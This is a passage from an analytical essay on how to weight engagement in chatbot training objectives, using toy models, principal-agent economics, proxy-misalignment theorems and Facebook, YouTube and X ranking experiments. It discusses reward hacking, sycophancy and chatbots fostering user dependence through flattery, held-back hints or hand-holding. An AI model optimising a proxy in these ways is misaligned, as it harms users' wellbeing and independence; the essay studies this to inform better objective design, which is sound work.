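"At first" matters because P and g hold only for the current parameters. The gradients change as the model does, so a penalty that was large enough in the first week of training may be too small in the third. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, for a broad class of ways to strengthen a proxy's influence, the true reward either moves in the same direction throughout or turns exactly once, for example by improving up to a threshold and then getting worse. So if a company found dependence falling early in training, that would be encouraging, but dependence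 could still rise later.

It would be better to keep measuring. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes one warning sign as a proxy that rises from one step to the next while an independent assessment of performance falls. But it adds that an exploit can be present from the start, in which case there is no such change to notice.

### An example with help and dependence

With only two kinds of behaviour, it is possible to work out exactly which weights succeed. Let h be how much a chatbot helps people and d how much it does to make them dependent, for example by ending each reply with a hint of something it has held back. Users like both, and both keep them talking, but d does more to keep them talking:

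- ratings = h + d
- engagement = h + 2d
- true value = h − d

A company trains the chatbot on ratings plus w times engagement. Collecting the terms gives

(1 + w)·h + (1 + 2w)·d

Suppose training can produce three versions. A plain one has h = 3 and d = 0, a clinging one has h = 3 and d = 2, and a curt one has h = 1 and d = 0. Their true values are 3, 1 and 1.

| w | Reward per unit of help | Reward per unit of d | Highest-scoring version |
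|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Clinging |
| −0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 | Clinging |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | Plain and clinging tie |
| −2/3 | 1/3 | −1/3 | Plain |
| −1 | 0 | −1 | Plain and curt tie |
| −1.2 | −0.2 | −1.4 | Curt |

Every row satisfies the sign constraint, but only weights strictly between −1 and −0.5 make the objective rise with help and fall with d, and so reliably select the plain version. At −2/3, the objective is exactly one-third of the true value, so it ranks outcomes exactly as the true value does.

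Weights on either side of this window fail in different ways. With a weight of −0.25, training still rewards d, though less than it rewards help. A company that looked only at its engagement charts might be pleased to have halved the reward for d, but its users would keep getting the clinging version. With a weight of −1.2, the chatbot gets more reward for being less useful, because help also keeps people talking. People then get a third of the help they could have had, though dependence is no longer the problem.

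The winning version's engagement falls from 7 to 3 to 1 down the table, as the monotonicity proof guarantees. Its true value rises from 1 to 3, then falls back to 1. So engagement can fall steadily while users first gain and then lose.

The window exists here because engagement responds to d more strongly than ratings do, relative to how each responds to help. In general, suppose that a unit of help adds r_h to the remaining terms and e_h to engagement, and a unit of d adds r_d and e_d, where all four numbers are positive. A penalty of size k punishes d if k is greater than r_d/e_d, and it still rewards help if k is less than r_h/e_h. Some k can do both only if

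r_d/e_d < r_h/e_h, or equivalently e_d/e_h > r_d/r_h

In the example, this is 2 > 1, and the window runs from 1/2 to 1.

Now swap the two measures, so that ratings = h + 2d and engagement = h + d. Users are very fond of the dependence-forming behaviour, but it doesn't hold them for especially long. The objective becomes

(1 + w)·h + (2 + w)·d

No weight can both punish d and reward help, because the first requires a weight below −2 and the second requires one above −1. A moderately large penalty is worse than none. At −1.5, the chatbot loses half a point for each unit of help and gains half a point for each unit of d, so a version that is both unhelpful and clinging would score higher than all three versions above.

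The man who sends his chatbot one short message before each decision may be a case of this kind. He might well rate its reassurance highly, and it takes very little of his time. If a company put a negative weight on minutes of use to reduce his dependence, it would mostly make the chatbot less likely to give longer, more useful answers to everyone else.

Real chatbots have many habits that make users dependent, and each has its own minimum penalty on engagement needed to discourage it. A single weight has to exceed the largest of those minimums without also discouraging any important kind of help. If a habit raises ratings but doesn't increase engagement, no penalty on engagement will discourage it.

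The window can also differ between groups of users. Suppose the first group's window is from 0.5 to 1, as above, and a second group has the same engagement formula, h + 2d, but rates the chatbot by 2h + 2.4d. The second group's window is from 1.2 to 2, which doesn't overlap with the first. With a penalty of 1.1, training would discourage help for the first group and still encourage d for the second.

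The window can also move over time. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the relationship-seeking models lost most of their initial lead in how engaging people found them. If ratings follow the same course, the reward for d shrinks as the novelty wears off, and a smaller penalty would be enough in later weeks. A penalty that adjusts automatically might keep up with such changes, which a fixed weight can't do.

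### Paying for several tasks at once

Economists have studied a very similar problem in designing pay. An employer wants several things from a worker, can measure only some of them, and has to decide how much to pay for each measure. Here the company corresponds to the employer, the training process to the worker, and the weights to wages.

The classic treatment is by Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. One of their examples is a teacher who can spend effort on basic skills, which tests measure, or on higher-order thinking, which they assume nobody can measure. If the school pays for test scores, the teacher may shift effort away from thinking. The best rate of pay for test scores has the same sign as

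B1 − B2·(C12/C22)

B1 is the benefit of a little more effort on basic skills, and B2 is the benefit of a little more effort on thinking. C12 measures how much harder effort on one makes effort on the other, and C22 measures how quickly effort on thinking gets harder as the teacher does more of it. If B1 = 1, B2 = 2 and C12/C22 = 0.75, the expression equals −0.5. The school should then pay teachers less when test scores rise, even though basic skills are valuable in themselves.

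This result gives reasons both for and against the sign constraint. It shows that a negative weight can be right even for something good, so a penalty on engagement could be right even though engagement is often a sign of usefulness. But the correct sign depended on the other task and on how the two tasks compete, so neither the school nor an AI company could work it out from the measured quantity alone.

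Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider a worker who can lower the measured result without effort. A teacher whose pay fell as test scores rose could tell pupils to leave the answers blank. It can then be best not to tie pay to the result at all, even when the activity is valuable and the employer measures it perfectly. A chatbot can lower its minutes just as easily by ending the conversation. This is a reason to prefer a zero weight to a negative weight, unless the remaining terms penalize abrupt endings heavily.

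Their best-known conclusion is that a fixed wage can beat any bonus scheme. They prove it for a homeowner who hires a builder. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time but can't measure the builder's courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless without them. Any bonus for punctuality would draw all the builder's attention to punctuality.

The builder on a fixed wage has no bonus for anything, and works decently because people are willing to do a certain amount of work anyway. A chatbot with a zero weight on minutes is still trained on ratings, and all the optimisation pressure goes into raising them, so the builder's case doesn't quite support setting wE to zero. The equivalent of a fixed wage would be to stop optimising altogether, or at least to do much less of it.

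Later economists made the relation between a measure and its proper weight more exact. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, presents a simple version with two actions. Let f list how much each action adds to true value and g list how much each adds to the measure. If each action costs the worker half its square, the best bonus on the measure is

b = (f1·g1 + f2·g2)/(g1² + g2²)

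This equals the length of f divided by the length of g, times the cosine of the angle between them. A measure should get a large weight if it points in nearly the same direction as true value, and zero weight if the two are perpendicular.

The formula gives an odd result for the help-and-dependence example, where f = (1, −1). Used alone, ratings have g = (1, 1), and their best weight is zero. They reward help and dependence equally, so they are useless. Engagement alone has g = (1, 2) and a best weight of −0.2. Used together, the best weights are 3 for ratings and −2 for engagement, because

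3(h + d) − 2(h + 2d) = h − d

Ratings go from worthless to very valuable once engagement is used to correct them, and the proper penalty on engagement becomes ten times as large. The ratio of −2 to 3 is the −2/3 in the table. Gibbons and Kaplan make the same general point about companies in *Formal Measures in Informal Management*, where they say that a company can improve a bonus scheme by paying for a second measure and using both.

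Gibbons credits George Baker with clarifying that a measure is good if rewarding it leads to valuable actions. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) therefore describes measures by their distortion and their risk. A close correlation with what the employer wants is not enough, because the same outside events can affect both. A division's earnings and its parent company's share price both rise in a boom, yet paying managers for this year's earnings may lead them to neglect the long run. The correlation between minutes and emotional dependence in the chatbot trials has the same weakness, because loneliness could raise both and a penalty on minutes would do nothing about loneliness.

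A more sensitive measure does not always call for a heavier weight. *Balancing Performance Measures* (Datar, Kulp and Lambert, 2001) shows this for workers with several tasks, even if the measure matches the firm's aims perfectly. In the chatbot example, replacing engagement = h + 2d with a measure equal to h + 4d would lower the minimum effective penalty from 0.5 to 0.25. A company that found a better detector of clinging behaviour would be wrong to double its penalty in response.

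Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI directly. They assume that a system divides a limited amount of effort among several qualities. The evaluation drives a share λ of its behaviour, and the developer's real aims drive the rest. For each quality that the evaluation covers, they compute the ratio

λ·(reward weight/true weight) + (1 − λ)

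A quality that the evaluation misses has a ratio of only 1 − λ. When the qualities are equally hard to produce, the system overinvests in those with a ratio above 1 and underinvests in those below it. Suppose λ is 0.8 and the evaluation gives user satisfaction twice its true weight. Satisfaction then has a ratio of 1.8, which Wang and Huang would expect to produce sycophancy. If nobody evaluates people's ability to manage without the chatbot, that ability has a ratio of 0.2. Removing a reward for minutes of use changes neither ratio.

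The model depends on effort being scarce, so that a system can't put the same effort into both pleasing people and making them capable. That seems right for some choices, such as whether to use a short reply to explain or to flatter, but less obviously right for a chatbot that could do both in two paragraphs.

In the older paper, Holmstrom and Milgrom note that an employer can encourage a task either by paying for it or by paying less for whatever competes with it. A chatbot company could similarly change the ratings instead of the penalty, perhaps by training its raters to mark down replies that encourage dependence. If that cut the ratings' response to d from 1 to 0.2, the window in the main example would widen from between 0.5 and 1 to between 0.1 and 1, and a mild penalty would be enough.

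### When the right sign is positive

The same problem arises in regressions with several variables. A coefficient describes how two variables move together when the others stay the same, so it can have the opposite sign from their plain correlation.

Suppose that in the main example, help varies a lot between responses (with a variance of 4), while d varies less (with a variance of 1) and independently of help. Engagement then has a correlation of about +0.32 with true value. Longer conversations tend to be better because differences in length come mostly from help. But when a regression predicts true value from both ratings and engagement, the coefficient on engagement is −2, because among responses with equal ratings, the ones that keep people longer are worse. An analyst who relied on the correlation alone would give engagement a positive weight when it should be negative.

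The reversal can also go against the sign constraint. Return to the case without a window, where ratings = h + 2d and engagement = h + d, and let d be the thing that varies most (a variance of 4, against 1 for help). Engagement now has a correlation of −0.6 with true value. An inspector who saw that number would naturally demand a weight of zero or less. But the formula that recovers true value is

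3 × engagement − 2 × ratings = h − d

The correct weight on engagement is +3. Ratings are the more contaminated measure here, and engagement is needed to separate the help in them from the d. A rule that forbids a positive weight on engagement excludes the correct weight. The best prediction the rule allows gives engagement a weight of zero and ratings a weight of about −0.41. It explains 58% of the variation in true value, down from 100%, and would penalize help if used as an objective.

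No company is likely to train a chatbot to get low ratings, so this case is mainly a warning about the reasoning behind the rule. Even a strong correlation between minutes and harm doesn't determine the sign of the weight on minutes, which depends on what the other measures already capture.

*Choosing the Right Weights* (2023) studies how feeds should weight different kinds of behaviour. Even without dependence, the choice involves how well a behaviour indicates that the user values an item, how noisy the predictions of that behaviour are, and how easily producers can adapt their items to exploit it. A like indicates value better than a click does, since people click on many things they turn out not to value. If a behaviour indicates low value, the study considers the opposite behaviour instead. This substitution is harmless in a proof but would be a loophole in a regulation, because a positive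 weight on "did not leave within ten minutes" rewards staying, whatever the sign of the weight on "minutes".

A rule with one sign for everything also doesn't account for differences in content. Kleinberg and colleagues compare a platform to a party host who keeps refilling the bowls. Refilling the crisps may make guests regret how much they ate, while refilling the salad is fine, and the best party still has some crisps. They suggest that platforms learn which kinds of content cause trouble and rely on engagement more for some kinds than for others. That could mean a positive weight for language lessons, which a strict sign constraint would rule out, and a negative one for gossip.

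The best defense of the constraint is that companies are more likely to set the weight on engagement too high than too low. They earn money from use, through subscriptions or advertisements. Their tests before a launch often last a week or two, which is long enough to see whether people enjoy a feature but probably too short to see whether they come to depend on it.

Ruling out positive weights helps if teams mostly err by setting the weight too high. Suppose the best weight is −0.5 and a team, misled by a short test, chooses +0.3. The constraint moves the weight to zero, which reduces the error from 0.8 to 0.5. Whenever the best weight is zero or negative, replacing a positive choice with zero brings the weight closer to the best one. The constraint does harm only when the best weight is positive. If it were +0.2, the constraint would increase the same team's error from 0.1 to 0.2. Because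 companies stand to gain from use, choosing a positive weight when the best one is zero or negative seems much more likely than the reverse for a companion chatbot. The difference is smaller for a language course, where coming back every day is most of the point.

This is a better reason to ban positive weights than to trust zero or negative ones. In the main example, weights of −0.25 and −1.2 both comply with the ban, and both give users the wrong chatbot. To do better, a company would have to estimate how strongly ratings and engagement each respond to help and to d. It could build versions of the chatbot that differ in one habit, give them to similar groups of people for several months, and let those people decide how long to talk. The trial by Kirk and colleagues did the first part, but its fixed schedule gave people little choice about how long to talk.

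## Setting the weight to zero

The simplest way for a company to satisfy the sign constraint is to set the weight on engagement to zero. The objective then doesn't directly reward the system for raising engagement, but it doesn't reward keeping engagement down either. Similarly, if a bakery stops paying its staff a bonus for using sugar but still pays them by sales, the cakes will stay sweet as long as customers prefer sweet cakes.

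Dependence is usually not in the objective to begin with, so taking minutes out of the sum doesn't change how the objective treats it.

### When an objective leaves something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove what can happen to the things an objective omits. They describe the world as a list of attributes, and people want more of each one. All the attributes draw on some limited resource, such as users' attention, so beyond some point raising one means lowering another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The designer gives the system a proxy objective that includes only some of the attributes and increases with each of them. The system then raises the proxy's value step by step until it can raise it no further.

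They prove (Theorem 1) that if this process settles down, every unmentioned attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If the process had settled with one unmentioned attribute still above its minimum, the system could lower that attribute slightly and spend the freed resource on an attribute that the proxy does mention. The new state would be possible, and its proxy score would be higher, because the proxy rises with the second attribute and doesn't depend on the first. So the process can't have settled.

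Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the problem with a feed that has four attributes: advertising revenue (which depends on watch time or clicks), engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four. Because attention is limited, the squares of the four can add up to no more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder and more costly, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

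Suppose the feed starts out with low revenue and high well-being, as a chronological feed might, and that no attribute can fall below zero:

| Revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first, optimising the proxy raises true utility from 16 to 20, but further optimisation lowers it to below 16. The last step in the table adds only 0.14 to the proxy and lowers true utility by almost 1.9. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find the same rise and fall whichever two attributes they put in the proxy.

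Setting the weight on watch time to zero is roughly equivalent to removing revenue from the proxy. The system then maximises engagement quality alone, which rises to 10. Diversity and well-being, which the designers never included in the proxy, still end at zero because all the attention that used to produce revenue goes to engagement quality.

In this example the damage is limited, because once an attribute is at zero, no more attention can be taken from it. Theorem 2 gives the condition under which the damage has no limit. For every level of true utility, the set of possible states that reach at least that level must be compact. Loosely, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level. If the condition holds, pursuing any incomplete proxy to the end takes true utility below any chosen level, provided that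 some unmentioned attribute can fall low enough. If it doesn't hold, a system could pursue at least one incomplete proxy to the end without this collapse.

The condition tends to hold when each additional unit of an attribute benefits people less than the last or uses up more of the resource. Both are common. For example, people usually enjoy the tenth joke in a feed less than the first.

### A person's independence as the missing attribute

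Suppose a chatbot's proxy is user ratings, r, and the unmentioned attribute is the user's independence, m. Suppose also that people value the two equally, so true utility is r + m, and that the shared limit is e^r + e^m ≤ 10. Because of the exponentials, each further unit of either one uses up more of the limit than the last.

| Independence (m) | Highest possible ratings (r) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
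| 2 | 0.96 | 2.96 |
| 1.61 | 1.61 | 3.22 |
| 0 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| −3 | 2.298 | −0.70 |
| −6 | 2.302 | −3.70 |

Between the last two rows, the user loses three units of independence and the ratings rise by about 0.005. That is a bad trade, but training on ratings alone favours it, because when independence has zero weight, any rise in ratings outweighs any loss of independence.

Even a small positive weight on independence would stop the slide much sooner. If the company maximised r + 0.1m, the best choice would be m = −0.1 and r = 2.2. That is still worse than the balanced outcome in the second row, but far better than −6. However, a company can only give independence a weight if it can measure it, and usage logs don't record it.

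This model fits some uses of a chatbot much better than others. The proof works only if independence competes with ratings for something scarce, such as the user's time. A student with an essay due at midnight can get the essay written or learn how to write it, and will probably give a higher rating to a chatbot that writes it. But someone who asks how to change a tyre may rate the answer highly and also be able to change tyres from then on. Making that person less capable would free nothing for the system to use elsewhere, so the proof fails at that step. The theorem is therefore worrying to the extent that a chatbot's users face a trade-off like the student's.

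The proxy must also keep rising with every attribute it includes, and many training signals don't. Once a program passes all its tests, leaving the user more helpless can't improve its score, and a rating out of five can't go above five. A negative weight on minutes spent with the chatbot also breaks this assumption, because the objective falls as minutes rise. You can fix this by counting time away from the chatbot instead, but then time away has to compete for the same resource as every other attribute, and it may not.

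Even when the assumptions hold, the theorems describe only where optimisation ends. In the feed example, users gained until all four attributes were equal. A company that stopped training early might well stop while its users were still gaining, though neither theorem shows how to find the turning point. Theorem 2 also requires that independence can fall far enough to outweigh the gains. Independence can't fall forever, but a person who can no longer decide anything alone has arguably lost more than good answers can make up for.

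Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider protecting the unmentioned attributes by requiring the system to hold each one at its starting value. If the proxy values the mentioned attributes as people do, any rise in the proxy is then a rise in true utility, because nothing else has changed. This rule is far stronger than a weight of zero, but they concede that it is hard to apply to a large and unknown set of attributes.

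Their other remedy is to keep changing the proxy. As long as the system doesn't waste resources, a designer can guarantee some improvement by including in the proxy whichever attributes currently add the most utility for the resources they use. In the feed example, those are revenue and engagement quality at the start. By the second row of the table, all four attributes are equal, and the designer should stop. Someone therefore has to watch the attributes the proxy leaves out to notice when a proxy that was right at first has become wrong.

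### How much an objective would have to specify

If the trouble comes from what an objective leaves out, a company might hope to write a fuller one. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, calculate how much information about people's wishes a safe objective would need. They study a fixed objective that scores outcomes rather than the actions that lead to them, and a system capable enough to find the best way to score highly. They intend their analysis to cover objectives that developers learn from human preferences or write by hand.

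Their Theorem 1 sets a minimum, in bits:

information ≥ (1/p) · [V·log2(V/v) + (1 − V)·log2((1 − V)/(1 − v))]

V is the lowest value that people would accept. v is the average result plus half a standard deviation, which is roughly what they would get if the system pursued an objective unrelated to their wishes. For each outcome, a capable system aiming at it has some chance of bringing it about, averaged over the circumstances it might face, and p is the highest of these averages. The part in square brackets grows with the information needed to pick out one acceptable outcome. Since that outcome may be unreachable, the objective also has to cover about 1/p alternatives.

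If V = 0.5, v = 0.01 and p is one in a million, the bracket comes to 2.3 bits and the minimum is about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes. That is smaller than a typical photograph and would not be an obstacle. Marklund and colleagues expect far larger numbers in practice. For an AI system that maintains a company's software, they suggest describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and a safe objective might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes. How alarming the theorem is therefore depends on how rare acceptable outcomes are and how hard each one is to reach, and nobody has measured either for a chatbot.

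The theorem also assumes, unrealistically, that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. A developer who learns that a chatbot shouldn't cut one teenager off from her friends can infer the same about the next teenager. Marklund and colleagues relax the assumption in Theorem 2 by sorting outcomes into groups whose members are equally good. The formula keeps its form, but p becomes the chance of reaching a group. They argue that grouping need not help much, because similar outcomes may be about equally hard to reach in the same circumstances. If a group can be reached in many separate ways, though, p rises and the required information falls.

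The sign constraint contributes very little by this measure. Whether wE may be positive is a yes-or-no question, so the answer adds at most one bit to what the objective already contains about people's wishes. This is true even if the company learned a great deal about harmful use before adopting the rule.

Marklund and colleagues' Theorem 3, which they call "Goldilocks' Law", is more encouraging. They prove that however little information the objective carries, there is some objective and some limited amount of optimisation that improves on the best starting point a developer could choose without knowing people's wishes. This holds as long as some of the equally promising starting points could turn out better than others. Developers limit optimisation in roughly this way when they keep a language model close to its starting version or stop training early. A weight of zero on engagement is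 therefore less dangerous in a lightly trained chatbot than in one trained very hard on the remaining terms. Marklund and colleagues leave open what happens when a company trains a model for a while, freezes it and then releases it, as companies usually do with chatbots.

### Facebook's angry reaction

Feeds offer better evidence than theorems about what a zero weight does in practice, because platforms have removed engagement terms from working feeds and recorded the results. The best-known case is Facebook's "angry" reaction, one of five emoji, along with "love", "haha", "wow" and "sad", that people could use instead of a like. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merril and Oremus, 2021), a Washington Post article based on internal documents, reported that from 2017 Facebook's ranking treated each of these reactions as worth five likes. Posts that drew many reactions tended to keep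 people engaged. In 2019, Facebook's data scientists confirmed that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news.

Facebook eventually cut the weight on the angry reaction to zero. According to Nieman Lab's (2021) summary of the Post's findings, the company's data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation, "disturbing" content and graphic violence, and that their activity on Facebook did not change.

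This is a good result for a zero weight, because the content improved and the company lost nothing. The data scientists measured what people saw and how active they were. If people were as active as before, the case doesn't show that a lower weight makes people use a product less, let alone that it makes them less dependent on it.

Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects that the Post's headline and graphic could easily lead readers to think Facebook had valued anger above happiness, when all five reactions had the same weight. Techdirt also argues that the article buried how soon Facebook changed course. The company cut the angry reaction's weight to four likes in 2018, began demoting posts with a disproportionate share of angry reactions in 2019, and cut the weight to zero by the end of 2020. Other signals mattered much more throughout, since a comment could be worth up to 30 likes.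 The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, adds that people used "love" about 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", which was the least popular reaction.

Techdirt is right about the headline. It is less convincing about the speed, because cutting the weight from five likes to four was a small change, and the weight didn't reach zero until about three years after it was introduced. Its details mainly help explain the result. If angry reactions were rare and comments counted for far more, removing the weight on anger would barely have changed the order of most people's feeds, which may be why their activity held steady. The improvement would have come from the few posts that attracted a lot of anger.

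Facebook also changed the other reactions in 2020, cutting the weight of "haha" and "wow" to one and a half likes and of "love" and "sad" to two. Those cuts could account for part of the improvement. They did not change the weight of comments, even though infuriating posts attract many of them.

An earlier remedy had failed for a different reason. Nieman Lab reports that Facebook's software could halve the score of a post it classified as bad. This pushed most such posts well down the feed, but a few had scores as high as a billion, and half a billion was still enough to reach the top. A score of a billion would have to be halved 17 times to fall below a score of 10,000. One employee called it a "scary thought" that the "civic demotions" were not working.

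A zero weight removes everything a term contributed to the score, whether that was five points or 500 million, whereas halving the total leaves the inflated term in place. But the company has to know which term caused the inflation, because a zero weight on any other term won't remove it.

### Comments and shares on political posts

Comments had become so valuable because Facebook, trying to improve the feed, had rebuilt its ranking in 2018 to favour "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family. Later that year Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed Facebook about the results, according to internal documents obtained by The Wall Street Journal (2021). A BuzzFeed post about things that almost all white people are guilty of saying had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with one another about race.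 BuzzFeed's articles on self-care and animals had trouble reaching readers.

So a term that Facebook introduced as a proxy for friendship also rewarded quarrels. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Facebook survey of 100,000 people in 2018, which found no difference in general well-being between users with the new ranking and users kept on the old one for six months.

In August 2021, Facebook's *Political Content in Feeds* (2021) announced that the company was expanding tests that put less emphasis on how likely someone was to comment on or share a political post. Cunningham and colleagues quote an internal document with stronger wording, "We take away all weight", so the coefficients on predicted comments and predicted shares both went to zero for political posts. At the same time, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook plans to show users even less political news*, Facebook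 gave more weight to newer signals, such as how likely a person was to give negative feedback about a post. Because Facebook made both changes together, it is hard to tell how much removing the weight did on its own.

Facebook's leaders soon decided that this wasn't enough. The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2023 that in late 2021 Mark Zuckerberg and the board had chosen the most drastic option and told the company to demote posts on "sensitive" topics as much as possible. Views fell more for publishers that Facebook rated as high quality than for less trustworthy ones. Complaints about misinformation rose, charitable donations through Facebook fell in the first half of 2022, and users disliked the result. An internal analysis called it a "high and inefficient cost", according to The Washington Times (2023), and by summer 2022 the company had returned to a more gradual approach.

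The harsher measure went wrong because it acted on the topic of a post. A penalty on all political content demotes a careful news report as much as a hostile argument. Removing the weight on predicted comments takes away only the advantage that the hostile argument had gained by provoking people. This is a reason to set specific engagement weights to zero rather than suppress whole kinds of content. The gradual approach also coincided with a large drop in how much political content people saw. Social Media Today relays Meta's estimate that politics fell from 6% of feed views around the 2020 election to under 3%.

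The company later reversed much of this, which shows that a company can raise a weight it has set to zero. In January 2025, Meta said that it would show political posts more often and consider signals such as whether a user had liked a political post (SiliconANGLE, 2025). By September 2025, Meta had announced in *Our Approach to Political Content* that it would begin to treat political content more like other content.

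Throughout these years Facebook and its critics counted views, complaints, donations and satisfaction. A person who couldn't stop checking the feed would have appeared in those figures only as an active user.

### Clicks, watch time and waiting long enough

In 2012 YouTube switched from optimising for clicks to optimising for a mixture of clicks and watch time. The change reduced the influence of clicks by adding another measure of engagement, and it raised retention in the long run. If regulators had required zero weight on engagement to keep people from overusing the site, but had defined engagement as clicks, YouTube could have complied by maximising watch time alone.

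The company measured clicks and retention. A rise in retention could mean that viewers found better videos once misleading titles no longer gave videos an advantage, but it could equally mean that viewers found the site harder to leave.

Other experiments reported by Cunningham and colleagues show the same pattern over time. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had risen above that of a comparison group. Facebook tested the reverse by removing many of the quality terms from some users' ranking. Removing the terms that had held back clickbait and ad-heavy pages had the biggest effects. After a month those users were more active, seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users.

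These results suggest that a company may not always have to sacrifice use to treat its users well. Crude engagement bait seems to drive people away eventually, so a company that wants to maximize long-term use also has reason to cut the weight on clicks. An outsider who sees only the cut therefore can't tell whether the company wants to treat its users well or get them to use the product more.

### Feeds without predicted engagement

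The most drastic way to stop rewarding engagement is to stop ranking posts by predicted behaviour and show the newest first. Researchers and companies have tested such chronological feeds, or feeds close to them, several times. Cunningham and colleagues give the figures for the two internal experiments below and most of those for 2020. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) report their 2020 experiments in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, and Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) report their 2023 experiment on X, formerly Twitter, in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*.

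| Experiment | Length | Use, compared with the ranked feed | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | 10 days | Time down 3% and still falling | |
| Facebook, 2020 | 3 months | Time down 20% | 70% more views of untrustworthy content |
| Instagram, 2020 | 3 months | Time down 10% | 20% more views of untrustworthy content |
| Twitter, from 2016 | Years | 38% fewer posts seen per day | 8% higher rate of "marginally abusive" posts |
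| X, 2023 | 7 weeks | Engagement down 0.06 standard deviations (not statistically significant) | No significant change in well-being |

The 2020 experiments included 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users (Princeton SPIA, 2023). Besides time spent and activity, Guess and colleagues measured what people saw and believed. People on the chronological feed saw more political content on both platforms and less uncivil content on Facebook. Their political knowledge and their hostility towards the other party did not change significantly.

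Use clearly fell in most of these experiments. The ordinary rankings contained terms for quality as well as engagement, and a feed that sorts mainly by time loses most of both, which would explain the increase in untrustworthy and abusive material. So none of these experiments tests setting only the engagement weight to zero. A company that did this might well see a smaller rise in bad content, and perhaps a smaller drop in use as well.

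*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* gives another reason to distinguish never rewarding engagement from ceasing to reward it. Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned active American users of X to a ranked or chronological feed, and 4,965 of them completed the final survey. Some had previously used the ranked feed and others the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching in each direction. Turning the ranking on raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved political opinions in a conservative direction, but turning it off had no comparable political effect.

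Part of the explanation is that the ranked feed led people to follow conservative political activists, whom they kept following after the ranking was gone. Dependence could plausibly work the same way. Someone who has spent two years getting used to a chatbot trained to hold attention will not lose the habit on the day the developer sets the weight to zero.

For engagement itself, the evidence that the two directions differ is weak. The rise of 0.14 and the fall of 0.06 differ by 0.08, with a margin of error of about 0.13, judging by the published confidence intervals. The two groups also differed from the start, because the people on the chronological feed had chosen it over the default.

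A simulation in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (October 2026) suggests that a chronological feed can raise use as well as lower it. Switching to such a feed reduced engagement by an average of 1.5 retweets per user, but increased it in about a third of the months. This is consistent with the proof that a lower weight never leads to more engagement, because the proof compares two systems that each maximise their own objective and differ only in one weight, whereas a chronological feed replaces the objective.

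People's experience of a product can also change while the amount they use it stays the same. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes experiments that moved hostile political posts up or down in people's feeds on X. People who saw fewer of these posts reported about 5 points less anger and almost 4 points less sadness while using the feed. They opened the site 1.49 times a day, compared with 1.53 in the control group, a difference that could easily be chance. The time they spent there did not change significantly either, so a company that measured only time would have missed the effect on their emotions.

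These feed experiments show that removing or reducing an engagement term can change what people see, and sometimes how long they stay. None of them measured dependence, so they don't show whether anyone found it easier to stop using the product or managed better without it.

The lack of effects on well-being is only slightly reassuring. Cunningham and colleagues report that even large changes to ranking usually move broad measures like this by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. A simple experiment needs about 6,300 people in each group, more than the X experiment's whole sample, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations. Adjusting for people's earlier answers reduces that number, but dependence may be just as hard to move as well-being, and a small average effect could include a large effect on the few people most at risk.

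Purohit, Bergram and colleagues (2023) came closest to the question. They completely or partially restricted people's Facebook newsfeeds and asked whether the effect on time spent depended on how compulsively each person used Facebook. But they limited access to the feed rather than reweighting it. They also used compulsion only to distinguish between users, and the outcome they asked about was again time spent.

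## Penalising engagement and what takes its place

A negative weight on engagement rewards the system for reducing use, so training will cut back whatever was keeping people talking. The freed effort will go into something else. If it goes into an unpenalised behaviour that earns similar reward, that behaviour will substitute for the old one, and the users the company meant to protect may be no better off, or worse off.

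### Long flattery and brief hand-holding

Suppose a chatbot can put effort into three things: help (h), long flattering talk (v) and brief hand-holding (u), which settles people's small worries in seconds but leaves them unable to cope alone. None of the three can be negative, and they share a limit:

h² + v² + u² ≤ 1

The company can measure ratings and minutes, but not dependence:

- ratings = h + v + u
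- minutes = v
- dependence = v + 5u

Users like all three equally. For simplicity, only flattery takes up measurable time. A unit of hand-holding makes people five times as dependent as a unit of flattery.

The company trains the chatbot on ratings plus w times minutes, which equals h + (1 + w)v + u. With a limit of this shape, the chatbot scores highest by dividing its effort in proportion to the rewards, so h, v and u are in the ratio 1 : (1 + w) : 1.

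| Weight on minutes (w) | Help (h) | Flattery, or minutes (v) | Hand-holding (u) | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 3.46 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 3.67 |
| −1 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 | 3.54 |

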